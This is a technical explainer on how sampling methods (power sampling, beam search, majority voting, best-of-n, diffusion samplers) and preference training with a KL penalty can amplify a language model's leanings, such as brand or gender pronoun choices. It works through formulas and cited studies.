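Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the first method as an "exponent of sums" and the second as a "sum of exponents", and say that a common misconception is that the two are equivalent. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods can differ almost completely even for texts of two tokens. Their proof uses a tree of the same kind, in which a less likely first token leads to one ending and a more likely one leads to many endings.

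The exact size of the difference comes from Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. For a sharpening exponent α,

whole-text odds = token-level odds × e^((1 − α)(H_A − H_B))

where H_A and H_B are the Rényi entropies, of order α, of the possible continuations after each brand. Rényi entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and for n equally likely continuations it is ln(n). In the example, H_A is ln(3) and H_B is 0, so the factor is 1/3. It reduces the token-level odds of 2.25 to 0.75, which is A's 43 percent.

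In a long article, this factor can overwhelm the original leaning. Suppose entropy is 0.02 per token higher after A than after B. Over 500 tokens the difference comes to 10, and with an exponent of 2 the factor is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. With whole-text sharpening, roughly one article in 10,000 would then recommend A, mainly because articles about B are a little more predictable. With token-level sharpening at the same exponent, 69 percent of articles would still recommend A.

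Power sampling was designed for problems with right answers, where a single strong line of reasoning is often worth following, but even there it can favor a wrong answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) gives an example in which three moderately likely solutions share the correct answer and together outweigh one wrong solution. The wrong solution is the most probable single text, so after sharpening it outweighs the other three combined. In seven of the paper's nine combinations of model and test, power sampling made the most common answer among several attempts less accurate.

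Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call token-level sharpening "myopic" because it ignores what comes later. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a two-word example in which a lower temperature can make the complete texts more varied. One first word has a probability of 51 percent and leads to another near-even choice, while the other leads to an almost certain second word. Lowering the temperature makes more texts start with the 51 percent word, so more of them reach the second near-even choice. Lowering it further eventually removes the variety. Top-k and top-p also give different results when probabilities are rescaled at each token instead of once for the whole text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that for some models this difference grows in proportion to the maximum length of the text.

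Sampling whole texts from a sharpened distribution takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by drafting a passage, then repeatedly rewriting it from a random position onward and keeping or rejecting each new version according to the old and new versions' probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that random positions mostly led to changes of detail, since a text has few real decision points and many tokens that follow from earlier decisions. They therefore restart where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, which makes it more likely that the rewrite changes a real decision.

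## Beam search, voting and other ways of returning the favoured answer

Even at a temperature of 1, a model's favoured answer can be returned far too often, because the surrounding software may search through candidate texts, take a vote or select a candidate by score before showing the reader anything. Beam search and voting are mode-seeking, meaning that they look for the most probable text or the most common answer instead of drawing one at random. Selection by a reward model looks for a high score, so it can strengthen or weaken a leaning.

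### Beam search

Greedy decoding commits to one token at a time and can't go back. Beam search keeps several partial texts in play. With a beam width of 4, the software works like this:

1. It extends each of its four partial texts by every possible next token.
2. It calculates the total probability of each extended text.
3. It keeps the four most probable and drops the rest.
4. It repeats this until the texts are complete, then returns the most probable one.

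Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. No width involves random sampling, so the same prompt gives the same text each time, apart from differences caused by rounding errors.

A wider beam can return a different brand than greedy decoding. For example, a model that names the brand first might give A 60 percent and B 40 percent, then have three equally likely endings for A but only one for B. Greedy decoding writes A because it is the more likely first step. A beam of 2 keeps both brands after that step and compares the complete texts. It returns the one about B, which has a probability of 40 percent, while each text about A has only 20 percent.

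In Aina and Linzen's study of ambiguous sentences, beam search with a beam width of 16 hardly changed how often GPT-2's completions followed the less common reading. For an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, an older type of network, that reading fell from 19 percent of random completions to 10 percent of beam-search ones. But the 10 percent is only two sentences, because beam search produced one completion for each of 20 openings.

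The differences are larger in machine translation. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with random sampling on German-to-English translations. Where the human translation had "she", sampling reproduced it 35 percent of the time and beam search 4 percent. For "her", the figures were 33 and 2 percent. Beam search reproduced male pronouns more often than sampling did.

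This comparison may exaggerate the effect of beam search. Search improves translations so much that Roberts and colleagues trained the beam-search model on only a third of the data, so that both systems would score the same for overlap with human translations. With less training data, that model probably learned less about rarer words such as "she". Their tests on fully trained models avoid this problem. In those tests, beam search favored whichever pronoun was more frequent in the training data. It raised the male share of pronouns in translations into English and the female share in translations into German, where "sie" is the more common pronoun because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

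The width of the beam matters much less than the choice between searching and sampling. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) used English sentences that reveal a person's gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" When the gender contradicted the job's stereotype, the Spanish translation had the right gender 44.2 percent of the time with a beam of 5 and 44.9 percent with greedy decoding.

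Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, found that widening the beam from 4 to 20 lowered gender accuracy by about one percentage point in German, Spanish and Hebrew. They then chose, from the same 20 candidates, the one whose gender matched the English pronoun. Accuracy rose from 59 to 74 percent in German and from 46 to 64 percent in Spanish. The right form was often already among the candidates, but the system had discarded it by choosing the most probable one. Because the English sentences in both of these studies specify the gender, the results measure translation errors, not departures from a fair proportion.

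### Majority voting

In majority voting, or self-consistency, the software samples several complete answers and returns the most common one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts it among the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining. It can help a great deal on questions with right answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

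The effect on a leaning follows from the binomial distribution. Suppose that n is odd and each answer independently names A with a probability of 0.6. A wins if it gets more than half the votes, so

P(A wins) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers name A. With five votes, A wins with three, four or five of them, and the probabilities are 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. The table gives the percentage of votes that the favorite wins.

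| Answers per vote | 51 against 49 | 60 against 40 | 90 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 52 | 68 | 99 |
| 11 | 53 | 75 | over 99.9 |
| 51 | 56 | 93 | over 99.9 |
| 101 | 58 | 98 | over 99.9 |

For a model that leans 60/40 toward answer A, a majority vote over five sampled answers has about the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, and a vote over 101 has about the same effect as 0.1. Voting also adds to the effect of a low temperature. At 0.7, single answers favor A by 64 to 36, and a vote over 51 of them returns A 98 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent at a temperature of 1.

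An option wins a vote if it gets more votes than any rival, even without a majority. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the example of a correct answer with a probability of 30 percent, which can win if the wrong answers are scattered. The same applies to a brand with a probability of 20 percent against sixteen rivals with 5 percent each. With 40 answers per vote, the brand wins outright more than 80 percent of the time.

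Votes among a few answers to an open question are often close. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) took five answers per prompt from each of two small models. On average, the first model gave 3.8 different answers per prompt and the second gave 3.0. The winning answer had at most two of the five votes on 72 percent of prompts for the first model and 47 percent for the second. Chance therefore strongly influences a vote of five, which limits how one-sided the results can become.

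Unlike greedy decoding, voting can count different wordings together, so A can get its full 60 percent even when three openings split that share. The software must be able to extract the brand from each article. If it compared the opening phrases instead, B's single phrase would usually win.

Voting makes the leading answer more common whether or not it is correct. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 hard science questions and drew at least 64 answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. Taking a vote of 64 answers instead of a single answer lowered the chance of a correct result on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. The largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 percent and from 27 to 31 percent, because a few questions improved by a lot. On a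 question of taste, voting makes B rarer in the same way. B makes up 40 percent of single answers but wins only 7 percent of the time when 51 answers are put to a vote.

Voting separately on each prompt can preserve differences between prompts. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested whether AI agents chose the same actions when given the same request in different languages. Taking a vote of five raised agreement between repeated runs in one language by 0.07 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised agreement across languages by only about 0.05. If brand recommendations behave similarly, voting would make the answer to each wording more predictable, but customers who word their requests differently could still get different brands.

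### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the software draws n answers and a reward model scores them. The user sees only the answer with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that this returns a particular answer y, provided no two different answers tie:

P(y is returned) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

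F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A with a probability of 60 percent and B with 40. If the scorer rates A higher, the software returns B only when all n draws are B, so A's share is 1 − 0.4^n. That is 84 percent for two draws and 97 percent for four. If the scorer rates B higher, A's share is 0.6^n, which is 36 percent for two draws and 13 percent for four. If the scorer favours neither answer, A's share stays at 60 percent. Unlike in voting, the direction of the change in best-of-n depends entirely on the scorer.

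Real scorers also respond to clarity, length and other qualities, so a good article on B can beat a poor one on A. Suppose that the scorer prefers the article on A in 55 percent of mixed pairs. With two draws, A's share rises only from 60 to 62 percent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for such cases:

change in A's share = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

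Here g is 1 for an article that recommends A and 0 for any other, U is the fraction of the model's articles that score no higher than this one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. As n grows, the power n − 1 gives more weight to the highest-scoring articles. A brand can therefore gain from a large n even if the articles recommending it score poorly on average, as long as its share of the top-scoring articles is larger than its share of all articles.

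Shapira and colleagues tested whether best-of-n selection increases or decreases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that best-of-n amplified several kinds of slant, including brand promotion, when the slanted answers were also the better ones. In one such test, the share of slanted answers rose from 45 to 97 percent as n increased from 1 to 16. Best-of-n did not amplify slant when it was unrelated to quality.

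The choice of reward model can therefore matter as much as the language model's own leaning, and two publishers using the same language model with different reward models could end up with opposite slants. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that various reward models favour with those of survey respondents. The match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and it varied more with the reward model than with the demographic group used for comparison.

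### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models can produce outputs in proportions that differ from their own probabilities, even at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. They start with a text consisting entirely of blanks, called masks. At each step the network calculates probabilities for every masked position, and the sampler draws a tentative token for each. The sampler keeps some of these tokens and masks the rest again, and the network recalculates with the kept tokens in place.

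The sampler therefore needs a rule for which drawn tokens to keep. By default, LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, keeps those that had the highest probability. Che and colleagues call this "peeking" because whether a position is filled depends on which token the sampler drew there.

Suppose the first pronoun in a story has a 60 percent chance of being "he" and a 40 percent chance of being "she". A draw of "she" scores only 0.4, so the sampler is more likely to discard it in favour of draws at other positions. The sampler then draws the pronoun again later, and this time it may get "he". If the sampler kept every "he" but only half of the "she" draws, the final share of "he" would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent.

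Che and colleagues prove that, if the rest of the text stays fixed, peeking never lowers the odds of the more probable option. They estimated that it multiplies those odds by about 2.3 in LLaDA, enough to reduce the less probable option from 40 percent to 22 percent. For Dream, another open diffusion model, they estimated a factor of about 50, with a margin of error from 21 to 185. Dream's peeking rule is optional, and it scores draws with probabilities that the temperature has already sharpened. Scoring each position by its most probable token, whichever token was drawn, avoids the effect and takes a one-line change in LLaDA's code.

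To see how much the sampler added, Che and colleagues first measured the model's own leaning by running the network once on a fully masked story and reading off the probabilities of male and female pronouns. These probabilities closely matched the pronoun proportions in stories from a slower sampling method that should preserve the model's probabilities. They then generated stories about 60 occupations with the usual samplers, at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9.

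For managers, LLaDA gave a female protagonist a probability of 66 percent, but its default sampler wrote one in only 21 percent of stories. Peeking alone cannot explain this, since it should have raised the female share above 66 percent. The order of writing also matters, because a sampler that first fills the positions where the model is most confident tends to write words that make a male protagonist more likely before it reaches the first pronoun. Che and colleagues tested this by stopping stories just before the first gendered word and finishing them in random order. Among prompts where the model was close to evenly split, 69 percent of the stories begun in confidence order had male protagonists, against 49 percent of those begun in random order.

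Che and colleagues fitted a line across all occupations to predict the log-odds of a female protagonist in the stories from the log-odds in the model's probabilities. Faithful sampling would give a slope of 1, and a steeper slope means the sampler exaggerates the model's leanings. LLaDA's default sampler had a slope of 1.80. The line is also shifted toward men. When the model's probability of a female protagonist is 66 percent, the line predicts women in about 60 percent of stories, so the manager result is an extreme case.

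Peeking accounted for less than half of the excess slope. With the rule that ignores the drawn token, the slope was still 1.53, which is 0.28 lower than with peeking, before rounding. For Dream, the slopes were 2.97 with peeking and 2.33 without. The low temperature presumably accounts for much of the rest, because LLaDA's slope without peeking fell below 1 as the temperature rose.

Raising the temperature did not remove the effect of peeking. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.3, the slope fell from 1.81 to 0.57 without peeking, but only from 2.00 to 1.43 with it. A higher temperature makes the sampler draw more unlikely tokens, but the peeking rule rejects many of them. Switching to the other rule and raising the temperature to 1 produced barely readable text, with Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters in 87 percent of the English stories. Che and colleagues instead propose Fork-First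 Sampling, which settles the protagonist's gender before writing anything else.

Opinions narrowed similarly. Che and colleagues asked both models 250 multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and drew 20 answers to each at a temperature of 1 without truncation. They counted a question as collapsed if one option made up at least 90 percent of the answers even though the model had given no option a probability above 70 percent. They also compared the entropy, a measure of variety, of the answers and of the model's probabilities.

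| Model and rule | Entropy kept (percent) | Questions collapsed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, peeking | 42 | 13.6 |
| LLaDA, not peeking | 78 | 2.8 |
| Dream, peeking | 45 | 16.0 |
| Dream, not peeking | 87 | 2.0 |

Even exact sampling would have kept only about 91 percent of the entropy, because 20 answers are a small sample. At a temperature of 0.5 with a top-p of 0.9, collapse was much more common under both rules. It affected 37 percent of LLaDA's questions with peeking and 29 percent without, and 42 percent of Dream's with peeking and 35 percent without. At that setting, the lower temperature and truncation caused most of the narrowing, and peeking increased it somewhat.

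## How preference training sharpens a leaning

Preference training is one possible cause when brand A appears in all thousand articles even at a temperature of 1. It shifts a model's probabilities towards text that raters like, and the size of the shift can be calculated from the rewards and one adjustable setting. Training can leave a 60/40 leaning unchanged, raise it to nearly 100 percent or reverse it, depending on those values.

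### The training objective

Developers who use RLHF don't maximize the reward alone, because the model could then drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The quantity they maximize is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the texts y that π writes. It is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. The setting β determines how heavily training penalizes a given departure from the reference model.

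For any prompt, one distribution maximizes this quantity:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

R(y) is the reward for text y, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition of π*, the objective becomes β ln(Z) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is negative unless π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum. It rearranges the formula into R(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a constant and fits that expression directly to the raters' comparisons.

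GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compared the probabilities of two texts at this optimum. Z cancels out of the ratio, which leaves

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (R(A) − R(B)) / β

### Equal rewards and small gaps

If A and B have the same reward, the last term is zero and the odds stay the same whatever the value of β, so a 60/40 leaning remains 60/40. If the rewards differ, the odds change by a factor of e^(gap/β), so a small gap can have a large effect when β is small.

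If articles on A score 0.05 higher than articles on B and β is 0.01, the factor is e^5, or about 148. It raises the odds from 1.5 to 223, and A's share from 60 percent to 99.6 percent. If articles on B score 0.05 higher instead, A's share drops to 1 percent. The table gives A's share after training, in percent, from a starting share of 60 percent.

| β | A scores 0.05 higher | Equal scores | B scores 0.05 higher |
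|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 71 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.001 | over 99.9 | 60 | under 0.1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the KL coefficient. At that setting, if two texts are equally probable before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring text becomes more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

B needs only a slightly higher reward to overcome the original leaning toward A. The two become equally likely when B's reward is higher by β × ln(1.5), which is 0.04 at a β of 0.1 and 0.004 at a β of 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a toy problem with two good answers. The reference model favored the answer with a reward of 0.75 over the answer with a reward of 1 by nearly 7 to 1. According to the formula, the preference should switch at a β of about 0.132, and in training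 it did so between 0.15 and 0.10.

The paper also examines a penalty that uses the reversed divergence, averaged over the reference model's texts instead of the new model's. This penalty has a different optimum, but options with equal rewards still keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. It therefore can't restore an option that the reference model rarely produced, although many researchers expect it to preserve variety.

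### Narrow majorities among raters

A small difference in how many raters prefer each option can create a reward gap. In the usual reward model, the log-odds of a rater choosing A over B equal the reward gap between them. If 51 percent of raters choose A, the gap is ln(51/49), or about 0.04.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this split to show that, with no penalty, the model gives only the majority's answer, because ever answering B lowers the average reward slightly. With the penalty and an evenly divided reference model, A's share is 51 percent when β is 1, 60 percent when β is 0.1 and 98 percent when β is 0.01.

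The optimal model's odds are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. β acts on the raters' odds as temperature acts on a model's odds, and developers commonly set it far below 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of raters disagree, standard RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude.

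A leaning depends on the size of B's share, which the KL penalty protects only if β is large compared with the reward gap. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), however, uses the same formula to present the penalty as a guarantee against mode collapse, because the optimum never reduces an option's probability to zero if the reference model gave it some. That is correct, but a probability of 10^−43 is also above zero, and no reader will ever see a brand that unlikely recommended.

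### Collapse despite equal rewards

The formula describes perfectly completed training, and real training can narrow the output even when the formula predicts no change. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had favored before training.

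At the optimum, the ratio between answers 1 and 2 should have stayed the same, but the penalty for changing it is small. If a model moves from a 60/40 split to always giving the more common answer, the divergence is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. With a β of 0.01, the penalty is 0.005, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Training uses random samples, so a chance run of one answer can easily shift the model by more than such a weak penalty can correct.

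Two later papers explain the pressure more generally. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the goal of maximizing average reward, and says the KL term only opposes that pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that collapse is easier for a language model to learn. To produce one correct text every time, the model only has to make each next token of that text very likely, whereas spreading its output over all correct texts in their original proportions requires the right probabilities at every point where those texts diverge. If the model can't represent that spread exactly, a small β drives it towards a few texts. The paper makes this prediction only qualitatively and doesn't estimate how far the narrowing goes.

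The claim that equal rewards preserve the odds describes the target of training, and a model may miss that target in a consistent direction. GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards so that models continued to produce both answers in many runs, which shows that the narrowing was not inevitable.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Rewards for A and B may also be unequal for a reason that has nothing to do with shoes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor typical text, meaning text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. They point to psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often encountered. As a measure of typicality they use the log-probability that a base model gives to a text, and they write the reward as

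R(y) = quality(y) + α × ln(π_ref(y))

The weight α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. A further noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If A and B are equally good, the quality terms cancel too, and training raises the reference odds to the power γ. For a choice between two single tokens, this has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that the sharpening is now part of the model.

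When α equals β, γ is 2, and a 60/40 leaning toward A becomes 69/31, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. When α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7 and A's share rises to 94 percent. If a user then samples from the trained model at a temperature of 0.7, the combined sharpening exponent is γ/T, or about 9.6, and A's share reaches 98 percent.

For longer answers, γ applies to the probability of the whole text, as the exponent in power sampling does. A preference for typical text therefore makes the single most probable text even more likely, and that text may not recommend the brand with the higher total probability across all texts.

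### The evidence for a typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

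The effect persisted when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, with α at 0.46 and 0.49. They also sampled 2,500 comparisons from each of four other preference datasets. Across five base models, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

These tests are stronger evidence that typical text gets higher ratings than that raters are biased toward it. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The four additional datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers in them could simply have been better. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's. A reward model trained on such data would still learn to favor typical text, whatever the raters' reasons.

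### Why α and β need a common scale

The 94 percent figure illustrates the formula but isn't an estimate for any real assistant. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole text. These are the same for a one-token answer, but in a 500-token article, a difference in the total counts for only 1/500 as much in the average. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ for such an article would be about 1.01, and a 60/40 leaning would hardly change.

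β also varies widely. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports training GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at β values from 0.05 to 2. If an α of 0.57 applied in the same units to a one-token choice, A's share would be 63 percent at a β of 2 and 99 percent at a β of 0.05. But there is no reason to expect the units to match. Doubling every reward and also doubling β produces exactly the same model, so neither the size of the rewards nor β means much without the other. Calculating γ for a real assistant would require measuring typicality's effect on the same reward that the developer used, and knowing the β used with that reward.

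The final odds also depend on the reference model. The formula for γ assumes that raters prefer text that is typical under the same model that the penalty refers to. In practice, raters may prefer text that is typical under the base model, while the penalty refers to a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The final odds are then the fine-tuned model's odds multiplied by the base model's odds to the power α/β. If fine-tuning had reversed the leaning, the raters' preference for typical text would partly undo the reversal.

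### How the reward-gap and typicality accounts fit together

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the training objective, while Zhang and colleagues call the preference data the more fundamental cause. The arithmetic is the same in both accounts. If raters reward typicality with a weight of 0.57, a 60/40 leaning by itself creates a reward gap of 0.57 × ln(60/40), or 0.23. Dividing that by a β of 0.1 gives 2.3. Since e^2.3 is about 10, the odds rise tenfold, from 1.5 to 15, which is again a probability of 94 percent.

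*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* points out that the KL penalty combines a reward for variety with a reward for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Both have the weight β, and together they reproduce the reference model's proportions. Raters' preference for typical text adds α to the second weight only, so the ratio of the second weight to the first becomes (α + β)/β, which is the exponent γ.

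Training doesn't change the odds between equally good responses unless the preference data favors typical text. Even a strong preference has little effect when β is very large. This kind of sharpening therefore depends on both the data and the objective.

The accounts differ in which favorites they can explain. Rewarding typicality makes already probable text more probable, so it could turn a mild preference for a well-known brand into a strong one. Other reward gaps can promote text the reference model rarely wrote, as when OpenAI's reward for playful style led its models to use goblins in many of their metaphors.

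### Models that cannot produce a 70/30 split

Asking a model for a stated split and counting the answers directly tests whether it can produce given proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently identified the likelier option from the instruction and gave it every time.

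Other targets produced similar results. A request to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent produced the first option 98 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent of calls.

Raising the temperature could not fix this. For the 70/30 request, the gap between the top two logits was 14.75 nats (natural-log units of log-odds), or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Reducing that gap to the 0.85 nats needed for a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the API's maximum is 2. Gaps for the other targets ranged from 3.75 to over 16 nats. Without the 70/30 instruction, the gap between A and B was only 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture made the answer more one-sided.

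The same model could describe the distributions well. In a separate set of five tasks, Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target distribution. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives 0.30. The average distance was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, but 0.03 for the two that asked for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves. The prompting method Verbalized Sampling makes use of this difference.

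A model can easily describe a target when the prompt already contains the numbers. In the survey, the model had to supply the proportions itself, so those results are more informative. The researchers gave GPT-4o one-sentence descriptions of American respondents and asked it to answer opinion questions as those people. They repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. The answer never varied in 57 combinations, and in 80 the same answer came up more than 90 percent of the time, although real people who share an age group, income bracket and party still disagree.

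Across 100 questions, answers pooled from 100 personas had an average distance of 0.46 from the survey results. Asking the model once for the whole distribution reduced that to 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help, so a poor choice of personas can't account for the error. The model still had much of the information about minority opinions, but its single answers rarely expressed it.

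### From base model to assistant, stage by stage

To find out whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three assistants with their base models. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, all three base models also missed both five-option targets by 0.30 or more.

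Post-training can improve a particular split even while it makes the average worse. On the 70/30 target, the Llama assistant came within 0.02, while its base model was off by 0.15. The Mistral assistant's probabilities became more one-sided even though its developers describe it as the product of supervised fine-tuning without RLHF.

OLMo-2 is an open model with published checkpoints, so researchers can compare its successive training stages. Its average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 41 percent of the total rise, DPO for 44 percent and reinforcement learning for 15 percent.

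Not all further training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder received trillions of additional tokens of ordinary pretraining, and its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. Jang and colleagues also took the difference in weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version and added varying fractions of it to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. For OLMo-2, the distance rose from 0.236 with none of the difference added to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125 percent. The different prompt formats for base models and assistants are therefore unlikely to have caused the main result.

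### The role of the fine-tuning data

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracks the newer Olmo 3 through three post-training routes that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

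| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training but learned from different data. Think lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and a second round of fine-tuning on examples from a wider range of sources recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. DPO then removed a good part of the variety Instruct had at that point.

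Like pretraining, fine-tuning pulls a model towards the proportions in its training text. If the examples name A 95 percent of the time, a model that started at 60 percent will move towards 95. When the examples come from other assistants, the model may also pick up narrowness that preference training produced in them, even if its own fine-tuning involves no raters.

The RL-Zero models complicate the argument from β because they kept 93 percent of their variety despite training with no KL penalty. Training without the penalty allows variety to collapse but doesn't force it to when many answers earn the same reward. These models also improved less, solving 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 93 percent for Think, so part of their variety consisted of mistakes.

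On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated the removal of mistakes from narrowing among correct answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics and under 10 percent on one programming test. Narrowing the answers to a request for a running shoe removes no mistakes, because that request has no wrong answers. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety.

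These percentages don't directly measure a leaning. Sixteen articles could all recommend A in very different ways, or describe both brands' merits in similar language. The figures also include some sharpening from decoding, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout.

Whether fine-tuning or DPO has the larger effect depends on the model and the measure. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracks the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, as OLMo-2 models write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO reduced it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for fine-tuning. In the earlier test of requested splits, the two did almost equal damage to the smaller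 model.

### Fine-tuned models that vary too much

Fine-tuning doesn't narrow every model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. In a population split 60/40 between A and B, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. For a model that always answers A, it is 100 percent, so the ratio of the model's chance to the population's is 1.92. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

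The researchers tested four small assistants on three opinion surveys. Three of the assistants had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 before any further training, and the fourth's was close to 1. On programming problems, two of the four assistants wrote programs that varied more in structure than those written by human programmers.

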